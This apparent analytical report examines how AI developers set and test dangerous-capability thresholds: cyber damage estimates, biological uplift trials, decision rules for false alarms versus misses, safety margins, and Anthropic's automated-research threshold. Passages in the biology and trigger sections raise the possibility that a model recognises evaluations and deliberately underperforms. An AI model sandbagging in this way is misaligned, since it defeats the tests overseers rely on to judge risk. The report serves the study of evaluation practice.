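| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide harm from cybercrime without AI | $500 billion a year (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion) | Outside estimate, from surveys of victims and spending on security |
| Success rate for two kinds of attack on large companies | 60% | Measured in a simulated attack |
| How the $500 billion divides among ten kinds of attack | For example, 50,000 attempts at $4 million per success | Assumed, and chosen to add up to $500 billion |
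| Extra attempts because of AI | 2 to 20% | Assumed |
| Success rates for the other eight kinds | 0.1 to 30% | Assumed |
| Effect of restricting access | From almost no exposure to twice that of public access | Assumed |

The 60 percent figure comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. The result in an earlier evaluation was three out of ten. With so few attempts, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 88 percent. Real corporate networks may also be harder to attack than the simulated one.

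The measured ability has little effect on the total. The estimate is $55.9 billion for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the simulation twice in ten attempts, and $49.9 billion for a model that never completes it. Almost three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, email fraud, common malware and ransomware against small firms. For these crimes, the calculation uses an assumed increase of 10 to 20 percent in the number of attempts because of AI. If a regulator used this calculation with a limit of $1 billion a year, a model that failed every attempt at the simulated attack would be at almost 50 times the limit.

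Anterola and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They ignored the help that AI gives defenders, but calculated that even if this cancelled out all the extra phishing, fraud and other common attacks, about $18 billion would remain. Depending on which estimate of worldwide cybercrime is used, the result for public access ranges from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. The central estimate would fall below $1 billion only if the assumed number of extra attempts were about 68 times too high. The conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion a year is therefore much more certain than the exact figure.

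The estimate could also be too low, because it applies the 60 percent success rate only to the extra attempts. If the model also raised existing attackers' success rate from the assumed 50 percent to 60 percent, ransomware against large companies alone would cause another $20 billion in damage.

The paper acknowledges that its figure is only loosely comparable with California's $1 billion, because its figure is an annual total and California's is for one incident. In its data, only two kinds of attack cost more than $1 billion on average: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and a compromise on a national scale, at $10 billion. Multiplying the paper's assumptions for these two gives about 0.0026 extra successful attacks a year, or one every 380 years. Attacks through software suppliers average $500 million and would succeed more often, so some of those could also exceed $1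 billion. Even so, the same assumptions produce an enormous annual loss but very few of the incidents that SB 53 covers.

Any judgment about whether a company could safely release the model to a restricted group rests almost entirely on guesswork. Anterola and colleagues estimate the extra harm at $39.3 billion a year if the company filtered dangerous requests, and at $0.32 billion if it admitted only vetted users. To keep the extra harm below $1 billion, the company's safeguards would have to cut criminals' exposure to the model to about 1.5 percent of what public access would allow. Anterola and colleagues had no measurements of how well vetting works, so they treat the 1.5 percent figure as a target for auditors to check.

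They proposed requiring stronger safeguards once a model could complete the simulated attack at all, with a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts chosen in advance. Like Koessler and colleagues, they proposed a capability threshold, but their dollar estimate had little influence on where they set it, and they write that the threshold would stand even if their damage figures changed. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to propose a figure.

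## Thresholds set by what a model can do

Criminals attack computers every day, so researchers like Anterola and colleagues have some data on the damage. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that there is almost no data on them, and no company wants to wait for more attacks. Most companies therefore act when a model gains an ability that could make such an attack easier.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), when a model reaches a threshold of dangerous ability, the Forum's members assess its risk more closely and may add safeguards. They then decide separately whether the model, with those safeguards, is safe enough to release or train further. This lets a company avoid safeguarding models that are too weak to be dangerous and still act before anyone misuses a stronger one.

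### What has to be true for this to work

A capability threshold is useful only if the test measures the ability and the ability raises the risk. A biology quiz does not measure a model's ability if the model does well because it has memorised the answers. Even a model that can explain biology well has not raised the risk if the people it advises fail in the laboratory as often as before.

Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring abstract and disputed things such as ideology and democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate AI face a similar problem and should learn from them. They adapt Adcock and Collier's four levels to AI, and say that AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a test without first defining the concept precisely. Tests of mathematical reasoning, for example, start from different ideas of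 what it is. Some scores also correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about whether a measurement is valid. Their main example is a test for text that demeans social groups, but five of the seven are easy to apply to tests of biological ability:

| Kind of validity | Question about a biology test |
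|---|---|
| Content | Does it cover all the important parts of the ability, including practical work? |
| Convergent | Do other good tests of the same ability give similar results? |
| Discriminant | Does it measure more than general knowledge or a good memory? |
| Predictive | Do people succeed more often with the help of models that score higher? |
| Consequential | What happens to scientists and the public when a company acts on the score? |

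A test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. For example, a quiz that helps a biologist choose between two models may be a poor basis for deciding whether to restrict one of them.

### What counts as "significant" help

The three leading companies word their lower biological thresholds similarly. The table uses the texts that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026. Anthropic gave the 2023 baseline in its November 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5.

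| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Novice" actors | Actors with low to medium resources |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Uplift" |
| What the help leads to | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Creating known threats | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
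| Compared with | Tools available in 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | No date given |

Anterola and colleagues think the wording is similar enough to support a common standard, but the differences could still matter. A model that helped novices create a weapon but not deploy it could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's. As with the two companies' cyber thresholds, it might not cross Google DeepMind's either.

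All three companies leave the amount of help to judgement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) found the same in the frameworks of all its members, which call the help "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without saying how much that is. Suppose a model raises the share of novices who can finish a difficult but harmless laboratory task from 5 to 8 percent. Under any of the three companies' texts, one evaluator could call this significant because 60 percent more people succeed, while another could call it insignificant because 92 percent still fail.

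The choice of baseline is also difficult. If a company compares each new model with whatever is already available, including earlier models, small increases can add up without any one of them looking significant. Five models that each raised the chance of success by 15 percent would together double it. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline such as 2021 avoids it, but becomes less informative as publicly available tools improve.

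In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes its lower threshold, according to Anterola and colleagues.

Amazon has tried to define its term "material" more precisely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) specifies in advance who may take part in a trial, what kind of attack participants have to plan, and how to compare the results. Participants need a little relevant education but not a degree. In biology, for instance, they must have passed at least one college course. Some participants use only the internet and others also use the model. Experts then grade the plans without knowing who used the model. Uplift is material if it is statistically significant and large enough to be meaningful.

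The rule gives outsiders something to check, but what counts as "meaningful" is still a matter of judgment. Statistical significance cannot settle it, because a very large trial can detect a trivial effect and a small trial can miss a serious one.

In Amazon's trial, graders sometimes rated the instructions as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A company that looked only at the quality of the instructions could have reached a more alarming conclusion about the same model.

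### Knowledge tests that models have outgrown

Companies first relied mostly on written tests, because they are cheap and easy to repeat. Many of these tests have now saturated, which means models score too well for the results to distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. OpenAI has acknowledged that its long-form questions on biological threats have saturated.

Human experts average about 22 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions that several companies share. Anthropic used that average as its threshold for the test. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48 percent, so the test could no longer provide reassurance, even though the model was far from a perfect score.

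Anthropic used two cut-offs for another set of virology tasks. It treated a score below 50 percent as evidence that a model was under the lower threshold, and a score above 80 percent as evidence that the model was over that threshold. Scores in between called for more evaluation. This middle range is much like the State Failure Task Force's review band, although Anthropic does not make the comparison. Opus 4.5 scored 85 percent on one task and 91 percent on the other.

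Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio, which developed the Virology Capabilities Test, is moving its evaluations from "does the model know biology" towards whether the model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. Evaluators can study that more directly by giving a model to one group of people, withholding it from another, and comparing how the two groups do.

### Anthropic's trials with experts

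In its best-known trials of this kind, Anthropic asked people with PhD-level expertise to write a detailed protocol for a difficult virology task. A control group used only the internet, while the others also had a version of Claude that did not refuse dangerous requests. Uplift is the average score of the people who used Claude divided by that of the control group.

| Model | Average score with the model | Control group's score, calculated from the uplift | Uplift | Critical failures, out of 18 |
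|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Before the trial of Opus 4.5, Anthropic decided that an uplift above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal. Opus 4.5 came very close to an uplift of 2, which it would have reached if the people using it had scored about 0.01 higher on average.

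The uplift figure also depends on how well the control group does. Participants had two days in the trial of Opus 4 and four days in the trial of Opus 4.5, and the extra time helped the control group too. If the highest possible score is 1 and the control group averages 0.5, the uplift cannot exceed 2, however good the model is.

Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals and that the samples were small. In a hypothetical trial with nine people in each group, whose scores typically differed from their group's average by 0.15, an uplift of 1.97 would have a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.7, so nobody could tell whether the true figure was above or below 2.

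Anterola and colleagues list these results beside the lower threshold, but Anthropic used the trials to assess its upper threshold, which then concerned help to state weapons programmes. Anthropic has since rewritten that upper threshold. For the lower threshold, Anthropic ran a different trial with Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

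Results from 2026 do not show a steady rise. Experts judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The difference could be due to chance, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures for Mythos Preview and 6.6 for Opus 4.6.

If Anthropic kept the same scoring and marks, Mythos Preview passed the mark of 4.5. The scoring may have changed, because the summary gives 5.6 failures for Opus 4.5, while Anthropic originally reported 5.8. No participant produced a complete protocol, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the upper threshold. The company had always described its marks as conservative signals, not as the threshold itself, so it did not break a rule. But an outsider could not tell what trial result would count as crossing the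 upper threshold.

### From written answers to laboratory work

Two studies published in February 2026 suggest how much the result depends on the participants' task. Both used models from mid-2025 and compared novices who had access to AI with novices who had only the internet.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written questions and computer tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

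In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a real laboratory, working out how to do a series of tasks without an instructor. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) finished the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), though people with AI tended to get further before they failed. They also lost some confidence in AI during the study, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

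Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the largest trial of its kind to be made public, but its results do not rule out that AI doubled the chance of success. They also do not show how much the far stronger models of late 2026 would help.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests and laboratory studies. Written tests measure how accurate someone's answers are, while laboratory studies measure the chance that an experiment works, so 4.16 and 1.4 could both be right. But the laboratory result is more relevant to a threshold about what people can do in practice, and a company that had only the written tests could easily have overestimated the danger.

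A small trial can also make a company too confident. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared a new model, Beam, with an existing Chinese model, Kimi K3. Novices had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous virology project using only their assigned model. The difference between the models was not statistically significant, the sample was small, and one participant's result was an outlier. The developer nevertheless concluded that neither model offers novices material help.

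The comparison cannot support that conclusion by itself, because two equally dangerous models would also show no difference. To find out whether either model was more useful than the internet, the developer would have needed a group that used only the internet.

### Why a large gain at one step may not matter

When Anthropic tested Opus 4, its experts found a substantially higher risk in some steps of acquiring a weapon. But the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding, according to The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*. How much the higher risk in some steps matters depends on how all the steps fit together.

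Suppose a project has four steps, all of which must succeed. The numbers here are invented, and each is the chance that someone who has completed the earlier steps will succeed at the next one.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 30% | 50% | 4% | 10% | 0.06% |
| With the model | 90% | 50% | 4% | 10% | 0.18% |

The chance of completing the project is the four chances multiplied together. The model has made the first step three times as likely to succeed, but the person would still fail more than 99.8 percent of the time, mostly because of steps 3 and 4.

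The tiny chance of success is only partly reassuring, because it has tripled, and so has the expected harm. If success could kill a million people, an increase in its probability from 0.06 to 0.18 percent would be serious. A gain at an easy step matters less, because there is little room for improvement. If the first step already succeeded 80 percent of the time, even a perfect model could raise the chance of completing the project by only a quarter.

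The gain can also shrink because the model helps less skilled people pass the first step. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who try a project, the 300 most skilled pass the first step without help, and 30 of them finish. With the model, another 600 people pass the first step, but they are less skilled and only 6 of them finish. The model triples the number who pass the first step but raises the number who finish by only a fifth, from 30 to 36.

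But a chain can also be easier to complete than it looks. Anterola and colleagues note that some steps can be done in several ways, and a person needs only one of them to work. If there were three independent ways of doing step 3, each with a 4 percent chance of success, someone who could try all three would have about an 11.5 percent chance of completing it. They also warn that progress in laboratory automation and design software is already weakening some of the barriers to the later steps.

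A company that averaged a model's scores over all the steps would miss this and repeat the Fund for Peace's mistake of adding up unlike measures. It would do better to judge each capacity separately, as Lambach and colleagues do, though this comparison appears in none of these sources.

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues looked for but did not find a biological test that covered the whole process, that others had validated and could share, and on which models could still score higher.

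| Test | Unsaturated? | Validated or shared? | Covers the whole process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's long-form questions | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's expert trials | Not applicable | Partly | Only on paper |

They judged that the simulated network attack they recommended for cybersecurity met all three conditions. For biology, the most important missing evidence is about the steps that depend on practical skill, which few existing tests cover.

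### Acting before there is a valid test

Anthropic and OpenAI have dealt with this by treating models as if they had reached a threshold, as a precaution. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards although it had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy required them unless it could show that a model was far enough below the threshold, and Opus 4's results were too strong for it to show that. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 later that year, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached "High" for biology. Google DeepMind, by contrast, decided in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was below its threshold.

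There is a good argument for precaution. A company can use an inaccurate test for a dangerous ability as long as every model with the ability would pass it, so a simple quiz may be enough. Many harmless models will pass too, but adding an unnecessary safeguard is a less serious mistake than releasing a model that can help make weapons without one. Companies also keep releasing models while researchers gather better evidence. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

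The argument fails if a dangerous model can do badly on the test. A model might recognise the test and underperform, or the testers might not give it enough computing time. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, raises the second possibility about one of Anthropic's automated tests. Its reviewers estimate that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources.

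Precaution also becomes less informative as models improve, because once every new model passes the quiz, the lower threshold no longer distinguishes between them. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it might later remove the safeguards if they proved unnecessary, but it has kept the classification for stronger models, including Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1. The remaining decisions are about the upper threshold, and the evidence for those is thin. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that the model probably had not crossed the upper threshold, but noted that the judgement may have rested on fewer than ten experts.

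Legitimate scientists bear much of the burden. NTI's *Risky Business* explains that OpenAI's system typically gives only a general answer to a question that could be dangerous but might also have a legitimate scientific use. A vaccine researcher may therefore get less help than the model could provide, even if the model would never have been much use to a terrorist.

Anthropic at first tried to limit this drawback by keeping its filters narrow. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME in 2025 that the company was not trying to block help with every weapon that could kill people, and was more concerned with those that could cause a pandemic. By September 2026 it had given its newest models stronger safeguards, which also restrict research that could be used to make weapons, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO.

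## Choosing a trigger when false alarms and misses cost different amounts

How often a company should be willing to add safeguards to a harmless model depends on how much worse it would be to release a dangerous one without them.

### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose that someone has to decide whether to act, and that the probability of a bad outcome without action is p. Acting when nothing bad would have happened is a false alarm, which costs C. Failing to act when the bad outcome would happen is a miss, which costs M. A person who acts risks only a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. A person who does not act risks only a miss, with an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

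p > C / (C + M)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act when the probability is above 50 percent. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the trigger is 1/20, or 5 percent.

M includes only the loss that acting would have avoided. If a safeguard would prevent half the damage, M falls from 19 times C to 9.5 times C, and the trigger rises from 5 percent to about 9.5 percent. A weaker safeguard is therefore worth using only when the danger is more likely.

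### Why most warnings of rare events are false

Suppose that 2 percent of countries fail in a year, and that a forecasting model is right 80 percent of the time about both the countries that fail and those that do not. Its results for 1,000 countries would be:

| | Fails | Does not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| No alarm | 4 | 784 | 788 |

Only 16 of the 212 alarms, or about 7.5 percent, are true. The model's error rate is the same for both groups, but there are 49 times as many countries that do not fail as countries that do.

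These alarms can still be useful. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a government should act on every alarm, because the 7.5 percent chance that an alarm is correct is above the 5 percent trigger. If a miss is only nine times as bad, the trigger is 10 percent and the government should ignore them all, although the model's accuracy is 80 percent in both cases.

### What King and Zeng found

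The State Failure Task Force borrowed the case-control study from medicine. Researchers studying a rare disease often compare all the patients they can find with a sample of healthy people, because collecting data on everyone would take too long. The Task Force similarly compared all the state failures with a sample of countries that had not failed.

This saves a lot of work, but it makes failure look much more common than it is. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 countries fail, and a researcher keeps all 20 but only 60 of the other 980. Failures are now a quarter of the sample. A country with a real risk of 10 percent would appear to have a risk of about 64 percent, because the sample leaves out most of the similar countries that did not fail.

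Researchers can correct for this, but *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng, 2001), the first independent academic evaluation of the Task Force's work, found that the Task Force had not. *State Failure* (King, 2005), a short blog post, gives two examples. The Task Force reported a 72 percent probability of failure for Brazil when its model implied 11 percent, and 45 percent for Somalia when the correct figure was 4 percent.

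In both examples, the correction divides the odds of failure by about 21. Brazil's probability of failure falls from 72 percent, or odds of about 2.6 to 1, to 11 percent, or about 0.12 to 1. Dividing every country's odds by the same number does not change their order, so the Task Force could still have used its model to rank countries by risk. But a government that thought a miss was five times as bad as a false alarm would have set its trigger at about 17 percent, and so would have acted on the reported figure for Brazil but not on the corrected one.

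The error also made the Task Force's warnings look less cautious than they were. The Task Force predicted failure for any country with a score above 0.26, which seems to imply that a miss is about three times as bad as a false alarm. King and Zeng calculated that a score of 0.26 corresponded to a 1.6 percent probability of failure, so the implied ratio was about 60. They thought the Task Force might have been aiming for three. They did not say that 60 was too high, and noted that people in the countries at risk might think it too low.

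King and Zeng also concluded that the Task Force had exaggerated its forecasts' performance and that its findings about causes were biased, though they praised its data as the best available. They then built their own model, using neural networks and filling in missing data. It outperformed even the corrected version of the Task Force's model however heavily misses were weighted against false alarms, so a government could prefer it without first deciding how much worse a miss was. The sampling correction made more difference than any of their other changes.

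### Eighteen failures and 233 false alarms

Goldstone, Bates and colleagues published the Task Force's best-known model in 2010, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. They matched each of 117 outbreaks of instability with three stable countries from the same region and year, and compared conditions two years before the outbreak. The model needed only four factors: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. Partial democracies with bitterly divided factions were at by far the highest risk. Neural networks did not do substantially better than this model.

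The model classified more than 80 percent of both groups correctly. Goldstone and colleagues then tested whether it could have helped a forecaster at the time by re-estimating it for each year from 1995 to 2004 using only earlier data. They ranked nearly all the countries that were stable that year by risk and counted the riskiest fifth as alarms. This time they used a sampling correction that King and Zeng had published.

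The model raised an alarm for 18 of the 21 outbreaks, or 86 percent, and correctly gave no alarm in 81 percent of the other cases. It also raised 233 false alarms, so only about 7 percent of its alarms were correct. A forecaster who never raised an alarm would have been right 98 percent of the time, much like the coder who marked every case "no failure". A US Institute of Peace report described such models as having "a demonstrated accuracy of over 80 percent". Policymakers could easily take that to mean 80 percent of warnings come true.

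Goldstone and colleagues set the cut-off in their main analysis to make the false-alarm and miss rates as equal as possible, so that the choice would not be arbitrary. But equal rates are not the best choice for everyone. The riskiest tenth of countries accounted for 14 of the 21 outbreaks, so a government could also have acted only on those countries. The table compares the options, giving each false alarm a weight of 1. The figures for the riskiest tenth are approximate.

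| When to act | Outbreaks caught | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 19 | Total cost if a miss costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 399 | 1,260 |
| Riskiest tenth | 14 | 111 | 244 | 531 |
| Riskiest fifth | 18 | 233 | 290 | 413 |
| Always | 21 | 1,225 | 1,225 | 1,225 |

Extending the alarm from the riskiest tenth to the riskiest fifth catches four more outbreaks but adds about 122 false alarms. This is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 30 times as harmful as a false alarm.

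Some of these false alarms may only have been early. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries that entered the highest-risk tenth of their sample would become unstable within five years, and nearly 70 percent within ten.

The test was not entirely independent, because the modellers had chosen the four factors using data that covered most of the same decade. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model's predictive power peaked in those years and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, explain only part of the decline. A cut-off that suited one decade may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the costs have not changed.

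Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore later warnings. Roulston and Smith modeled this effect for weather warnings in *The boy who cried wolf*. In their simplified model, the best trigger was a forecast probability of about 58 percent, even when the burden of acting was very small compared with the possible loss. Britain's severe weather service used a similar trigger, 60 percent, for early warnings. The model assumes that forecasts of every probability are equally common, which, as Roulston and Smith acknowledge, does not suit extreme and rare events. But it shows that a trigger can be too low even when each false alarm does little direct harm.

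### How early an AI test should raise the alarm

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers, uses two scores to set a safety margin like the buffer Karnofsky proposed. If a model scores below the "early warning threshold", the developer is confident that it lacks the dangerous ability. The "hazardous capability indicator" is the score the developer would expect from a model that has that ability. The safety margin is the gap between the two scores.

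The margin has to be larger than the improvement a developer expects between tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies this principle by setting "alert thresholds" that show when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Anthropic's first policy also fits it, with a sixfold buffer and a new test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model just under the alarm would still be short of the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5 at its next test.

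If a company tests at fixed intervals instead, faster progress can use up the margin. Anthropic's current policy gives the example of effective compute growing ninefold a year, and explains that doubling that pace would mean 81-fold growth, because two years of progress would fit into one. Growth between tests would then be:

| Growth per year | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
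| 9-fold | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 81-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold |

A sixfold margin is enough in every case except the last. Testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute would avoid the problem, but only if effective compute tracks what makes models more capable. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress speeds up, but a company that waits for clear evidence of faster progress may already have used up its margin. Anthropic's threshold for automated research also covers a speed-up that the company expects but has not yet observed.

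In practice, the size of the margin has been hard to measure. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its log of policy changes that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin (Anthropic, 2026). It could not predict the margin confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests had also lacked basic methods for getting a model to perform at its best, which could make the real margin smaller than it seemed. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. By May 2025, its policy let it deploy a model without stronger safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which leaves the size of the margin to judgement.

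A wider margin gives a developer more time but produces more false alarms. Similarly, when Goldstone and colleagues tried to forecast instability four years ahead instead of two, their accuracy fell to 75 percent. But an early alarm about an AI model is often less wasteful than one about a country. If the developer's next model will probably need the safeguards anyway, a false alarm mostly means adopting them a few months too soon.

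AI models also differ from countries in how likely they are to be over the threshold. Few countries fail in any given year, but each new frontier model is likely to be closer to a dangerous ability than the last. The table shows what a test that is right 80 percent of the time about both dangerous and harmless models would reveal:

| Chance that the model is dangerous, before the test | After an alarm | After no alarm |
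|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |

The main problem shifts from false alarms to false reassurance as the chance of danger rises from rare to even. A developer that adds safeguards once the chance of danger reaches 5 percent should add them in the bottom row whatever the test result, because even a model that passes has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. For a pass to bring that chance below 5 percent, the test would have to catch about 96 percent of dangerous models. This is a good argument for the precautionary classifications of 2025, although nobody knows which row those models belonged in.

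### Different triggers for different actions

A developer can take measures short of withholding a model, such as adding filters, and set a separate trigger for each. Suppose a miss would cost $10 billion, filters would cost $100 million, and withholding the model for a year would cost $5 billion. If either measure would prevent the whole loss, the rule gives a trigger of about 1 percent for the filters and 33 percent for withholding the model. If the filters are already in place, withholding the model prevents less additional harm, so its trigger should be higher.

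Some companies have moved towards graduated responses, though not explicitly on these grounds. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels", lower thresholds with proportionate safeguards. Its first response to an alert also takes fairly little effort, since experts examine how close the model is to the dangerous level. Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold for automated research, because it was becoming hard to rule out that models had crossed it. In its current policy, Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible for milder precautions.

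A second test after an alarm can help as well. In the example where 2 percent of models are dangerous, an alarm from another test of the same quality would raise the probability that the model is dangerous from 7.5 to about 25 percent. This works only if the tests make independent mistakes. If a model recognises both tests and deliberately does badly on them, the absence of an alarm from the second adds little reassurance.

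If closer examination shows that a model is still far from the dangerous level, Google DeepMind may change the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the test was too easy. But a company that raises its threshold after every false alarm will get later and later warnings.

### Whether the formula gives false precision

Both the probability of a catastrophe and the harm it would cause are guesses, because no catastrophe of the kind these policies are meant to prevent has ever happened. If one expert thinks a miss would be 10 times as bad as a false alarm and another thinks 1,000 times, their triggers are about 9 percent and 0.1 percent. If estimates of the probability range from 0.05 to 5 percent, the formula can't determine whether to act. A policy that specified a trigger of 1.6 percent would imply far more precision than these estimates support.

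Any cut-off on a probability implies a ratio between the harms of a miss and a false alarm, whether or not anyone states it. The Task Force's cut-off implied a ratio of 60, apparently without its members realising. In Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6, the lowest answer covered every probability below 50 percent, and the company treated that answer as a no. Anyone who used 50 percent as the trigger for precautions would be acting as if wrongly clearing a model were no worse than wrongly restricting it. Anthropic probably does not believe that, and calculating the implied ratio would have exposed the problem.

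King and Zeng suggested surveying policymakers about how much worse they considered a miss than a false alarm. Elliott and Lieli (2010), in *Predicting Binary Outcomes*, go further by stating in advance how bad each kind of error would be and designing the yes-or-no forecast itself around those judgments. Both approaches give critics a specific number to dispute, but the number may still be wrong, so a developer should check whether its decision would change across the range of plausible ratios.

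The ratio also depends on whose losses are counted. A developer bears much of the loss from a false alarm, through lost sales and extra work, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a miss. Suppose a miss causes society 19 times as much loss as a false alarm, but the company would bear only a tenth of the loss from a miss and all of the loss from a false alarm. The best trigger would then be 5 percent for society and about 34 percent for the company.

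The formula is least useful for the most extreme risks. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the trigger is a probability of about one in a million, and no existing test could show that a model's risk is below that. The developer would have to take the precaution with every model, whatever its test results.

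## The dispute over whether AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic, METR and several commentators tried to work out whether the company had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, which was a doubling of the pace of progress. One estimate was a 1.97-fold increase. This is the best documented borderline case of any AI threshold, and much of the argument was about what the rule meant.

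### The wording, clause by clause

In February, Anthropic asked its staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher. Under the policy in force since July 2026, the test is instead whether a model could do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic does not think its latest model is close to that. But a general speed-up in the company's progress can also cross the threshold if it meets four conditions that Zinner (2026) sets out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

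Anthropic must "observe or expect" the faster pace. A measured speed-up is enough, and so is a forecast.

The pace must be double the baseline, meaning two years' worth of progress in one. Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The policy's summary of this condition does not specify how long "extended" means.

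The doubling counts only if it is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of it. A speed-up that came only from hiring more people or buying more chips would not count. "Plausible" is a weak standard, and "substantial" has no numerical definition.

Finally, the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues. The April version of the policy, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, required only that this "could" happen. Under either wording, a single lucky jump should not qualify.

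The other two leading companies also have thresholds for the pace of progress. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes a model that causes a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace must be sustainable "for several months". Google DeepMind's September 2025 text refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no multiple.

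Anterola and colleagues show that OpenAI's fivefold threshold and Anthropic's twofold one can represent the same gain in progress. A company that moves at twice its normal pace for a year gains an extra year of progress. At five times its normal pace, it makes fifteen months of progress in three months, which is also a gain of twelve months. The equivalence holds only if "several months" means three and both companies start from the same baseline. Because OpenAI's threshold requires a larger speed-up, Anterola and colleagues treat it as the minimum that all three companies have in effect accepted. They propose a common threshold of five times the trend for at least three months.

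### Why twice the output is not twice the progress

Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling the rate of progress differs from doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the gap between the two is large.

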